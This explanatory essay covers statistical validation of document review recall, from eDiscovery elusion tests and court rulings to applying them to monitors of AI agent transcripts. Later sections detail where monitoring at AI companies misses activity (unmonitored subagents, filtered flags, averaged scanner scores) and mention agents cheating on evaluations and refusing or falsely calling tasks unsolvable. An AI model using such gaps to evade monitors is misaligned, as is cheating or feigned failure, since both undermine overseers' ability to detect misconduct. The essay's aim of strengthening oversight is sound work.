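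In the passage Forrest quotes from the order, Singh is reluctant to let one side dictate the other's validation method. But Express Scripts still had to show its approach was reasonable, and on a limited record it had not. Singh was concerned that Express Scripts's method would produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". The ruling puts the burden on the party that wants the narrower test, but it doesn't rule out that such a test could be reasonable.

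Forrest also says that the court in the Uber passenger assault litigation rejected a proposal to validate with an elusion sample alone, but the citation gives the docket number of the insulin case. The main Uber ruling on the subject, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024), doesn't describe such a dispute. Both sides' drafts already required Uber to report results for documents marked relevant, documents marked irrelevant and unread documents. The court left the parties to submit the final protocol as an agreed order, which may be the source of the sample sizes Forrest reports. In a follow-up order, *Order Resolving Outstanding ESI Protocol Disputes* (2024), Magistrate Judge Cisneros wrote that the earlier ruling had resolved most of the disagreements.

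The parties fought over who could check Uber's labels. Uber wanted to run the validation and decide for itself whether to search further. The court instead let the plaintiffs' reviewers read every non-privileged document in the validation sample, without knowing how Uber had marked it, and record their disagreements. Uber had objected that this gave the plaintiffs too much insight into its search and that their proposed benchmark of 80% recall was unrealistic. The court accepted the benchmark as a trigger for discussion, but added that recall below 80%, or even below 70%, doesn't necessarily make a review inadequate.

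The court in the Uber case also required the parties to work out how to measure end-to-end recall, the share of relevant documents in the initial collection that survive the keywords, the software and the reviewers. It reasoned that Uber's lawyers must certify that they made a reasonable inquiry, so Uber should be able to show that they did. End-to-end recall accounts for relevant documents that the keywords remove, which the Broiler Chicken order does not cover.

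In a separate case in July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for a random sample of training documents that Uber had marked irrelevant. An elusion test skips these documents. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample* (2026) quotes Judge Hixson as saying the request "has merit". He refused in the same ruling to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85% because the production deadline was 11 days away.

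The matter is unsettled. The parties in the Zelis litigation had submitted competing proposals on the validation method, among other issues, according to a *Joint Status Report* (2026). Ahmadia and colleagues complain that federal courts have said too little, and too specifically, to give lawyers a general standard.

### An experiment in a real lawsuit

O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, tested the elusion method on documents from an Irish lawsuit over accounting practices before the collapse of a large insurer, with about US$1 billion at stake. The researchers took 169,000 documents from a collection of more than 300 million and grouped the 55 requests for documents into ten topics. Ten barristers, working in pairs, searched for each topic with two TAR tools, one using Grossman and Cormack's continuous learning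 method and the other from a leading commercial provider. Each tool was used first on half the topics, with a gap before the same topic came up again. A pair was to stop when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three successive batches of 200.

The researchers then estimated the commercial tool's recall in three ways. The original barristers read an elusion sample, an independent reviewer read the same sample, and an independent reviewer also read a blind sample drawn from every pile. For the blind sample, the researchers grouped documents by which tool had found them and how the barristers had marked them, then took 400 from each of ten groups and 1,600 that neither tool had brought up for review. The lawsuit settled before the work was finished, so only six topics have all three estimates.

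| Topic | Blind sample of all piles | Elusion sample, original reviewers | Elusion sample, independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

In five of the six topics, the original reviewers' elusion test gave a figure 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the blind sample did. In Topic 4, the elusion test gave the lower figure.

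O'Halloran and colleagues attribute this partly to reviewers knowing that they are reading supposedly irrelevant documents and that the job is nearly over. That is plausible, but the last two columns don't show a consistent bias. The independent reviewer's reading of the elusion sample raised the recall estimate for six of the ten topics, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. If the original reviewers had routinely overlooked relevant documents to finish sooner, the independent reviewer should usually have found more and lowered the estimate.

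The figures for topic 9 show how unstable the test can be. The barristers had marked roughly 1,100 documents relevant and left more than 164,000 unread. In a sample of 2,395 documents, which the paper calls typical, 91% recall corresponds to about two relevant documents and 40% to about 24. So two readers who disagreed about some 22 of the 2,395 documents could reach opposite conclusions about the review. The 91% figure is hard to believe, because barristers using the other tool marked about 2,400 documents relevant for the same topic.

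The paper also argues that elusion tests are nearly meaningless in collections rich in relevant documents, because even many misses hardly change the estimate. The formula doesn't support this. If reviewers have marked 50,000 documents relevant and 20% of the 100,000 unread documents are also relevant, those 20,000 misses lower estimated recall to 71%.

The study is good evidence that elusion-only estimates can be badly wrong, but weaker evidence of how wrong they usually are. The printed formula for the blind sample omits the scaling by pile size that the Broiler Chicken protocol requires, though the paper cites that protocol as its model. The study's five authors also had an interest in the result. Two of them, Grossman and Cormack, hold the trademark on the method that won, and the team wanted to convince the court that this method was no worse than the commercial tool the opposing side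 was using.

*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024), a shorter paper based on the same litigation, proposes two ways to embed blind assessments in a TAR process, and compares the recall of the process with what people would have achieved by reading everything. This should help with the end-of-job problem, since a reviewer who can't tell a test document from ordinary work has no reason to treat it differently. The paper also argues that recall estimates need independent assessments to be valid, and that even then they are useful only for comparing methods, so by that standard neither the 76% nor the 37% is very informative on its own.

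### The case for the cheaper test

The elusion test is popular partly because it is easy to run and explain. It needs one sample from one pile, and people can calculate the result by hand. Ahmadia and colleagues list two Illinois decisions, from 2018 and 2023, that describe it as a way to validate a review. The test is also useful for checking whether the software left many relevant documents unread. But the result is misleading when lawyers report it as the recall of the whole review. Forrest cites a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion sample implied 100% recall and a blind sample of the whole collection gave 64%.

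Its defenders can also appeal to proportionality. American federal rules limit discovery to what the case justifies, given the money at stake, the parties' resources and the importance of the evidence. At 20 to 25 documents an hour, a knowledgeable lawyer needs 120 to 150 hours to read the 3,000-document Broiler Chicken sample. Leaving out the two piles that people have already read saves 40 to 50 hours. O'Halloran and colleagues say their alternative needs no additional effort, but that can't be right for a party that now reads only an elusion sample. The Broiler Chicken order lets a party argue for smaller samples where 3,000 documents would be too many.

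But proportionality is a better argument for sampling a few of the documents marked irrelevant than for sampling none. In Forrest's example, a sample of 100 would have contained about 40 relevant documents, and a lawyer could have found them in an afternoon or so.

Producing parties also worry about disclosure. Weiner and Backhouse (2019), who represent employers, link the attention the Broiler Chicken protocol received to arguments over revealing irrelevant documents and reviewers' decisions. But a party can sample every pile without showing its opponent the irrelevant documents. The Broiler Chicken order requires the party to hand over only the relevant ones, along with the table of labels. The Uber order goes further and lets the plaintiffs read documents that Uber considers irrelevant.

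### One sample across the whole collection

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a simpler design for reviews that combine several methods, which is to draw a single random sample from the full collection. The reference reviewer labels the sample, and recall is the share of the sample's relevant documents that the review delivered. Nobody has to divide the collection into piles or weight the results. This helps when some documents were screened with keywords, others with a classifier and others with a language model, because people can easily lose track of a pile.

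The disadvantage is that most of the sampled documents will be irrelevant. A random sample of 3,000 from Forrest's collection would contain about 363 relevant documents, of which reviewers had found about 135. Estimated recall would again be 37%, but with a margin of error of about five percentage points, compared with under three for the Broiler Chicken design. The difference is larger when relevant items are rare. A sample of 3,000 from the 100,000 agent records described earlier would contain about 15 relevant ones, too few to estimate recall precisely. Separate samples also show which step lost the documents, and so what to fix.

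Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which Forrest identifies as the unnamed provider whose tool and elusion test did badly in the Irish study. Forrest has advised plaintiffs in both the Uber and insulin cases, and plaintiffs benefit from stricter tests. Grossman wrote the Broiler Chicken protocol but served as Uber's expert witness. They largely agree that a recall estimate for a review with several steps should cover documents from every step, and their agreement carries some weight because they have competing interests.

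### What an oversight team should copy

An oversight team can start by listing every point at which a relevant record can be missed. Suppose the machine flags 1,000 of the 100,000 agent records, including 300 of the 500 relevant ones. The overseer reads the summaries, opens some of the records, recognises 180 relevant ones and closes the other 820 as harmless, including 120 that are relevant. If the team samples only the unflagged records, it will miss those 120 and estimate recall at about 180 / (180 + 200), or 47%. True end-to-end recall is 180 / 500, or 36%.

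To find the missing 120, the team has to sample the closed records as well. It should keep the records the overseer closed after reading only a summary separate from those the overseer opened before closing, because the first group can reveal a problem with the summaries and the second a problem with the overseer's judgement. If another filter sits between the first flag and the human reader, the records it removes are another group to sample. At Anthropic, such a filter removes nearly all the transcripts that the monitors flag.

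The team should then mix the samples, add some records that the overseer confirmed as problems, and give them to someone who did not make the original decisions. That person needs the full records, without the machine's flag, score or summary and without the overseer's verdict. The team also has to remove anything else that reveals how a record was selected, such as an incident number assigned only to confirmed cases.

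## Who decides what was relevant

The recall a team calculates depends on what the reference reviewer considers relevant, however carefully the team draws and blinds its sample. Another reviewer could get a different figure from the same documents. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of a generative AI tool with a team of contract lawyers, and a later reanalysis showed how much of the result depended on whose judgement of relevance was used as the reference.

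### The Redgrave study

Robert Keeling and three colleagues took 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid-industry papers. A document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated, or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Mentioning opioid sales was not enough. The team then ran two separate reviews of the documents.

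In the managed review, 24 people worked with Relativity's continuous-learning software. Cimplifi, which supplied the reviewers, says in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that they did not know they were part of a study. They read 34,409 documents in the order the software suggested and left 10,595 unread, but labelled those later. In the other review, a lawyer wrote prompts for Relativity's generative tool, aiR, which labelled every document. In *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's own blog, Keeling puts the human effort at 1,123 hours for the managed review and about 18 for aiR.

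An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result, and judged 73 of them relevant. The percentages below come from *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026), and the counts are calculated from them.

| | aiR | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
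| Precision (95% interval) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |

The recall intervals are wide because only the 73 relevant documents out of 1,000 count towards recall. For the managed review, the standard error is √(0.644 × 0.356 / 73), or 5.6 percentage points, which gives a margin of about 11 points at 95% confidence. A single relevant document moves the estimate by 1.4 points. To halve the margin, the expert would have needed four times as many relevant documents, and at this prevalence would have had to read about 4,000 documents to find them.

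Even so, the two intervals don't overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. But the intervals account only for sampling error, on the assumption that all 73 of the expert's judgements are correct.

The managed review's elusion test had nevertheless implied 100% recall. Cormack and Grossman's figures show that the software put about 71 of the 73 relevant documents in front of the reviewers, who rejected 24 of them. The 100% figure was therefore nearly right for the software, which missed only about two, but wrong for the review as a whole. The Redgrave team, quoted in Forrest's article for ACEDS, adds that the software also trained on the reviewers' mistakes. Each wrongly rejected document trained it to treat similar documents as irrelevant.

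### Why Cormack and Grossman call the figures incomparable

Cormack and Grossman object that the recall figures, 87.7% for aiR and 64.4% for the managed review, measure different tasks. A document counted for the managed review only if the software retrieved it and a contract lawyer then marked it relevant, whereas every document aiR flagged counted without a human check. If the contract lawyers had made the final decision in both reviews, recall would have been 64% for the managed review and 59.5% for aiR. With no human check in either, it would have been 97.2% for the managed review's software and 88% for aiR.

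The unchecked comparison is weaker than it looks, because to reach 97.2% the party would have to hand over all 34,409 documents that the older software had queued, or 76% of the collection. aiR flagged only about 22% of the expert's sample. Cormack and Grossman concede that using the older software this way would probably be disproportionate. The comparison with human checks is fairer, but the contract lawyers recognised only 66% of the documents the expert considered relevant, so no tool could have scored above 66% once they had filtered its output.

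They also point out that the contract lawyers, the person who wrote aiR's prompts and the expert each had their own idea of relevance. aiR may have scored higher because the prompt writer's idea happened to be closer to the expert's. The two reviews also balanced recall and precision differently. aiR came close to 88% recall only on a liberal setting, which counts documents it rated "marginal" and those it marked as errors.

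Cormack and Grossman have a stake in the outcome because they developed continuous active learning and a rival method called S-CAL, which needs human labels for only a fixed sample. They report that S-CAL, trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels, roughly matched aiR. Relativity, which promotes the study, also has a stake because it sells aiR. Both analyses rest on one case and one set of confidential prompts.

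The reanalysis mostly succeeds as a criticism of claims about the technology. But the original comparison is a reasonable way to judge what a client receives, which is the output of the whole process, including the reviewers' mistakes. By the expert's standard, the contract lawyers rejected about a third of the relevant documents, and the review without contract lawyers lost fewer.

### How often reviewers disagree

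Researchers often measure agreement by overlap, also called the Jaccard index. It is the number of documents that both reviewers mark relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them marks relevant. In the Redgrave sample, the expert marked 73 documents and the contract lawyers 124, with 48 in common. At least one of them marked 149 documents, so the overlap is 48/149, or 0.322. Yet they gave the same label to 899 of the 1,000 documents. When relevant documents are rare, two people can agree 90% of the time and still disagree about most of the documents that either of them marks relevant, because nearly all of their agreement is on documents that both mark irrelevant.

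Cormack and Grossman compare this overlap with earlier studies:

| Who labelled the documents | Overlap |
|---|---|
| One state archivist, labelling the same records twice, for three categories | 0.602, 0.642, 0.806 |
| Redgrave's expert and aiR on its strict setting | 0.421 |
| Redgrave's expert and S-CAL | 0.361 |
| Redgrave's expert and the contract lawyers | 0.322 |
| Retired analysts, two comparisons | 0.295, 0.350 |
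| Redgrave's expert and aiR on its liberal setting | 0.275 |
| Original reviewers and two later teams in a US Justice Department inquiry | 0.158, 0.163 |

Professional reviewers in the earlier studies disagreed about as much as the contract lawyers did, or more, and even the archivist's later labels did not fully match the earlier ones, so the contract lawyers were not unusually careless. On its strict setting, aiR agreed with the expert more closely than the contract lawyers did, an advantage that the recall figures don't reflect.

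The expert's own labels were not settled either. After the blind review, the Redgrave team went back to 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and aiR had flagged, and showed him the tool's reasoning. Keeling reports that the expert changed ten of them to relevant, and presents this as evidence that AI can help an expert. The legal-technology analyst Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, is less comfortable with it. If the ten changes were right, the expert had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. But no second expert checked the changes, so the tool's reasoning may have persuaded him to change labels that were correct.

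The second look also covered only documents that aiR had flagged and the expert had rejected, so any change to "relevant" could only help aiR. With the ten added, its recall would be 74/83, or 89%. The managed review's recall could have risen or fallen, to between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten the contract lawyers had marked relevant. Nobody tested whether reading the tool's reasoning would have led the expert to reject documents he had marked relevant. The headline figures still rightly use his blind labels. An overseer's team should likewise record its labels before anyone sees an AI's argument about them, and any second look should include both documents that only the AI marked relevant and documents that only the team did.

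### What reviewer error does to a bound

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a simple correction for relevant items that the people labelling an elusion sample overlook. Suppose a share η of the discard pile is relevant and the reviewers recognise at least a share s of the relevant items they read. The share they mark relevant will then be at least s × η on average. If the sample shows that this marked share is at most U, it follows that

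η ≤ U / s

In their example, 300 clean draws gave a limit of 1.22% at 97.5% confidence. The contract lawyers in the Redgrave study recognised 66% of the expert's relevant documents. If the reviewers here did the same (s = 0.66), the limit would rise to 1.22% / 0.66, or 1.85%. In a pile of 70,000 sentences, the filter could then have missed about 1,300 relevant ones, up from about 855. To get back to 1.22%, the team would need about 455 clean draws instead of 300.

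The correction still holds if the reviewers mark irrelevant items as relevant by mistake, because this raises U and only makes the limit more cautious than necessary. But it does depend on the reviewers actually reaching the assumed value of s, and 0.66 is only an estimate from 73 documents. Allowing for chance, the true value could be about 0.54, which would put the limit at about 2.3%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume that s is a minimum for every relevant item, not an average. This matters because the relevant items in a discard pile are the ones the machine missed, and people may also find them harder to recognise. Reviewers who catch 66% of relevant documents overall might catch only 30% of those. The limit would then be about 4%, but a team that had measured s on the whole collection wouldn't know that. A better way to estimate s is to take known relevant items that resemble the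 machine's past misses and hide them in the sample, although this covers only the kinds of miss that someone has already found.

The same correction does not work for recall. The 85% guarantee in their example also depended on the flagged pile containing at least 4,983 relevant sentences, and reviewers inflate that count when they mark irrelevant sentences as relevant. In the Redgrave study, the expert rejected 61% of what the contract lawyers had marked. At that error rate, fewer than 2,000 of the 4,983 would remain. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari say that a recall guarantee therefore needs either a second assumption, about how often reviewers correctly reject irrelevant items, or labels that someone has checked and settled.

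### Letting an AI label the sample

Human labels are slow to collect, so overseers might ask a language model for them instead. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. It could label all 99,000 discarded agent records from the earlier example, and if its labels were right, overseers wouldn't need a sample.

When relevant items are rare, even a small error rate can make a large share of the flagged items wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items break a rule and a judge wrongly flags just 0.1% of the harmless ones, roughly half of its flags will be wrong. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), researchers had a model look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 UK police incident logs. The model found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of them. After the researchers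 corrected for the errors human reviewers found, the estimate fell to 5.0%.

Labeling errors also distort recall figures. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) considers grading a diagnostic model against AI labels that are correct for 90% of ill patients and 95% of healthy ones. When 10% of patients are ill, the model's measured recall can be off by as much as 37 percentage points. Out of 1,000 patients, the labels would mark 90 of the 100 ill patients as ill, along with 45 of the 900 healthy ones. A good diagnostic model will classify most of those 45 as healthy, and each will then count as a miss.

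People can correct for such errors if they label a smaller random sample themselves. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Here θ is the true share of items that are relevant, p is the share of all items that the judge marks relevant, s is the share of relevant items that it marks relevant, and f is the share of irrelevant items that it marks relevant.

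Suppose the judge marks 1,188 of the 99,000 discarded records, so p is 1.2%. A person labels 1,000 of the records at random and finds six relevant. The judge had marked five of those six, so s is about 83%, and five of the 994 irrelevant ones, so f is about 0.5%. The formula gives

θ = (0.012 − 0.005) / (0.833 − 0.005) = 0.0085

or roughly 840 missed records, against the judge's raw count of 1,188.

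This estimate is fragile because f is calculated from only five mistakes. The 95% range for f runs from about 0.16% to 1.17%, and the formula gives more than 1,200 missed records at the low end and fewer than 50 at the high end. The value of s is even less certain, since it comes from six records. To estimate f precisely, the person would have to label thousands more irrelevant records, and finding enough relevant ones to do the same for s would take even longer.

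Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's overall figure and subtracts the judge's average excess in the human-labelled sample, so it doesn't require separate estimates of the two error rates. In the example, the judge marked ten of the 1,000 records and the person marked six, an excess of 0.4%. The estimate is therefore 1.2% − 0.4% = 0.8%, or 792 records. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

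This estimate may still be no more precise than one based on the human labels alone. Its margin of error depends mainly on how often the judge and the person disagree. Here they disagree on six records in 1,000, and six in 1,000 are relevant, so the judge's 99,000 labels add almost no precision. A refined version of the method, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are unreliable. In this example it would give them about half weight and cut the standard error by about 23%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a similar gain for search results, where adding a judge's labels to 30 human annotations reduced the standard error by 21%. Gains of this size save some human labeling, but people still have to do most of it.

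Lee and colleagues work out when their correction beats using all the human labels on a plain random sample. If half the items are relevant, the judge has to be right about 85% of the time on both relevant and irrelevant items. The required accuracy rises as relevant items get rarer, reaching about 99.5% when 0.5% of items are relevant. None of the seven judges they tested on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, though one did on an easier benchmark.

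### When the corrections fail

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which an AI judge flagged nothing and human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't help here, because when the judge flags nothing, it returns zero or a negative number whatever the judge's error rates are. Prediction-powered inference would at least fall back on the defect rate in the human sample.

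An AI-labelled elusion test has the same weakness. If the judge finds nothing relevant in 300 discards, the pile may contain little or nothing relevant, or the judge may be failing to recognise relevant items, which is more likely if it resembles the model that did the sorting. The division by s still applies, but if the judge recognises only one relevant discard in five, the limit rises from 1.22% to 6.1%.

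Teams also run into trouble when they measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. A standard score for a judge's quality, s − f, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. One judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with shared error rates, one comparison confidently put the weaker model ahead. An oversight team could make the same mistake by testing its judge on this year's agents and reusing the error rates for next year's.

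Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan–Gladen formula partly because, unlike prediction-powered inference with old labels, it remains valid when relevant items become more or less common but the judge's error rates stay the same. This conflicts less with Chen and colleagues than it seems, because a team that draws a new human sample from each discard pile avoids the problem and can use prediction-powered inference, which is more precise. A team that relies on old labels has to assume that the judge's error rates haven't changed, and Fiedler shows how badly that assumption can fail.

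Both methods also produce estimates with approximate ranges, and those ranges are unreliable when the human sample contains few relevant items. If an overseer needs a guaranteed limit, people should label the elusion sample themselves and use the exact calculation.

### Why importance is harder to agree on

The disagreements in the Redgrave study arose even though everyone worked from the same legal standard and each document needed only a yes or no. In the earlier *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested aiR on 1,600 documents from a real case. It reached 89% recall and 85% precision on relevance, but was less consistent at sorting documents by issue, where accuracy often depended on the nuances of the issue.

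Relevance is even less of a yes-or-no question for an overseer, who wants only what is important enough to know. People have to decide how important that is. Switching aiR from its liberal to its strict setting raised its overlap with the expert from 0.275 to 0.421, although the documents and the legal standard were the same. Two people who rank agent records in the same order can disagree just as much if one of them reports twice as many.

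Importance also depends on things outside the record. A summary may not need to mention that an agent switched off a faulty alert during maintenance. But if three other agents switched off the same alert that week, the overseer would want to know about all four. A reference reviewer who reads one record at a time can't know this, and later events may make a correct label wrong. Importance depends too on what the overseer already knows and has to decide. Someone deciding whether to keep an agent running needs different facts from someone investigating a single failure.

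For summaries, the difficulty starts earlier, because there is no ready-made list of facts to label. Cameron notes that the Redgrave study tested no summaries or chronologies, and that there is no answer key for marking a chronology right or wrong.

The overseer can narrow the question by writing down which decision the records are meant to inform and giving examples of what would change it. Two people should then label part of the sample independently, and the team should calculate recall against each person's labels as well as any agreed set. If recall is 80% by one person's labels and 50% by the other's, a larger sample will make both estimates more precise but won't resolve the disagreement. The two people need to go through the records they labeled differently and settle what the overseer wants to be told.

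## Checking AI that sorts agent records and alerts

Once a team has established what the overseer wants to hear about, it can run the elusion test on agent records much as lawyers run it on documents. The discard pile is the set of records the monitor did not flag, and it can be far larger than in a lawsuit.

Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's disclosures that its monitors screen roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform. If staff read 300 random unflagged transcripts and found nothing relevant, up to 1% of unflagged transcripts could still be relevant, or 500,000 to a million a week. To bring that maximum down to 1,000, staff would have to read at least 150,000 transcripts a week and find nothing.

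The flagged transcripts that no human reads are easier to check. At Anthropic, staff read only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged each week. If a random sample of 300 from the other 99,950 were all harmless, then probably no more than about 1,000 of those 99,950 would be relevant. A monitor has already marked these transcripts as suspicious, so a sample is also more likely to include relevant ones. This is probably the best place to start, because Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarisation and human-review steps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that the company occasionally updates its filters without measuring the effect on recall.

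Neither sample would include activity that the monitor never received. In March 2026, METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that the monitoring covered only Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and missed calls to subagents (helpers that a main agent starts). OpenAI reports that less than 0.1% of its traffic goes unmonitored, but out of tens of millions of sessions, that could still be 10,000 or more. Records of monitored activity can also be incomplete. When METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's internal agents, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because containers had reset or runs had ended early. If a sample of 300 from the recorded 90% contained nothing relevant, the relevant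 share of all activity could still be as high as about 11%, since everything in the missing 10% could be relevant.

### Summaries of summaries at Anthropic

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, explain how the company monitored what customers did with it. An ordinary classifier gives each interaction a score, but some misuse shows up only across many interactions. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from someone running a click farm to defraud advertisers. The team therefore added a method that works in stages:

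1. A language model summarises each interaction. The original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (short pieces of text or image data), and the summary is a few hundred. It records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the language used.
2. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report lists types of use and possible harms, and cites representative interactions.
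3. The model also assigns a level of harm, using written definitions and examples. Its prompt tells it to flag clearly harmful use even if the definitions don't cover it.
4. Staff use these levels to decide which reports to read. If a reader agrees that a report suggests a violation, they check the cited prompts and a random sample of prompts.

To validate the first stage, staff compared summaries with the original interactions, some from internal tests and some from real use. They rated each summary's accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale, judging 96% at least "mostly" accurate and 98% at least "mostly" complete. They considered this good enough for deciding whether an interaction was harmful.

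These are good results for single summaries, but the errors add up. If 2% of summaries lack something important, a report on a user with 200 interactions draws on about four incomplete summaries, and the model writing the report cannot recover what is missing. Sumers and colleagues also describe their sample as "diversified" rather than random, so the percentages apply only to the summaries they rated, not to all traffic.

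The team says the quality of the user reports is harder to measure because the reports contain more abstract inferences. It measured the precision and recall of the harm levels against its reviewers' judgements, then revised the prompt to improve the results. But reviewers read a user's interactions only when the report already looked bad. If a report made a harmful user look harmless, nobody would have read that user's interactions, and the recall figure would not have counted the miss. The random sample in the last step has the same limitation, so it can reveal reports that overstate the harm a user did but not reports that understate it.

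Sumers and colleagues call the method early research and say people don't read unflagged traffic because of privacy and scale. Scale is a weak objection to reading a random sample, since 300 randomly chosen records support the same percentage limit however much traffic there is. Privacy is a stronger objection when the records are customers' conversations, but a much weaker one when a company is checking its own agents' work on its own code.

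### How government evaluators check their scanners

Two government bodies that test AI models, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), read agent transcripts partly to check whether their test results are misleading. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a study of 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking-competition tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, so its pass rate understated what it could do. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel, and nobody could have read them all.

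To find agents that cheated on its tests, CAISI gives each transcript to three reviewer models, along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that test, including an "other" category. Each reviewer returns its findings, with a confidence score from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averages the scores and counts a detection if the average is 5 or more.

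Averaging the reviewers' scores makes false alarms less likely but can cause a real case to be missed. If a reviewer that finds nothing counts as zero, a transcript in which one reviewer is certain and the other two find nothing averages 3.3, and CAISI would not count it. Checking a sample of transcripts below the threshold would show how often this happens, but CAISI doesn't mention doing this when it describes the tool.

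*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), the joint guide that both institutes helped to write, does recommend such a sample. It brings together the practices of UK AISI, CAISI, METR and others. CAISI reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it contributed lessons from its own research. The seven steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, turn the purpose into a precise question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is any automated method of finding a pattern in logs, from a keyword search to a language model with a detailed prompt.

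To validate a scanner, a team runs it, has people label a sample of the results, and compares their labels with the scanner's. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* briefly gives the same advice. Dubois and colleagues add that if a scanner reports only what it detects, the team should also sample what it did not flag. Ideally, the people labelling should not know the scanner's labels.

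They also recommend stratified sampling, drawing from each group separately so that rare kinds of transcript are well represented. This is sensible, but as in the Broiler Chicken protocol, the team has to scale each group's counts up to the group's full size before it calculates recall. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 10,000 transcripts. The team labels all 100, plus 100 random unflagged ones, and finds 90 relevant transcripts in the first group and one in the second. Without scaling, recall looks like 90 / 91, or 99%. But the team labeled only 1 in 99 of the unflagged transcripts, so the one relevant transcript it found there represents about 99, and estimated recall is 90 / (90 + 99), or 48%. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed transcript.

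The guide's worked example is a scanner for refusals, which sorts every transcript into one of four categories, including "no refusal". The validation set can therefore reveal refusals that the scanner missed. On 400 labelled samples, a model chose the right category 99% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.998 for telling refusals from non-refusals. While reviewing the results, the team noticed that some agents gave up by claiming the task was unsolvable. It widened the definition of a refusal to include them and reran the scanner on the validation set. The change improved the scanner, but the second result is not independent evidence because the team had used those labels to make the revision. Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation set as an open question, but for unflagged transcripts it can be calculated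 from the zero-miss bound.

Estimating how many items an AI missed also requires a random sample of the items it did not flag. In *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, Möller (2026) used AI to sort 56,198 web pages and gave 37,983 of them low priority. A model then checked 300 low-priority pages and found possible problems on 100. Möller rightly presents this check as a stress test that cannot estimate the miss rate, because Möller deliberately chose riskier pages and no human confirmed the findings. The result therefore does not support extrapolating to more than 12,000 missed pages among all those given low priority.

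### What companies disclose about their own agents

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* looks at what AI companies publish about monitors that read transcripts after an agent has acted. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, knows of only two companies that have published anything on the subject, Anthropic and OpenAI. It concludes that outsiders can't judge from these publications how well either company's monitoring works overall.

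Both companies test their monitors on transcripts constructed to contain harmful behaviour. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, and Charnock and colleagues put the figure at above 80%. But GovAI points out that Anthropic does not report how many of the test transcripts reach a human. The filters let through about one flagged transcript in 2,000, so the share that reaches a human could be far below 80%.

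GovAI asks companies to report the share of activity they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of test transcripts that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Multiplying these shares gives a rough end-to-end recall. If a company monitors 95% of activity, 60% of test transcripts reach a human, and reviewers escalate 80% of those, recall is about 46%. The estimate applies only to the kinds of behaviour in the test, so GovAI also wants the test transcripts to resemble real cases.

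GovAI's recommendations don't include a random sample of unflagged records. Companies should probably report one as well, since it can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

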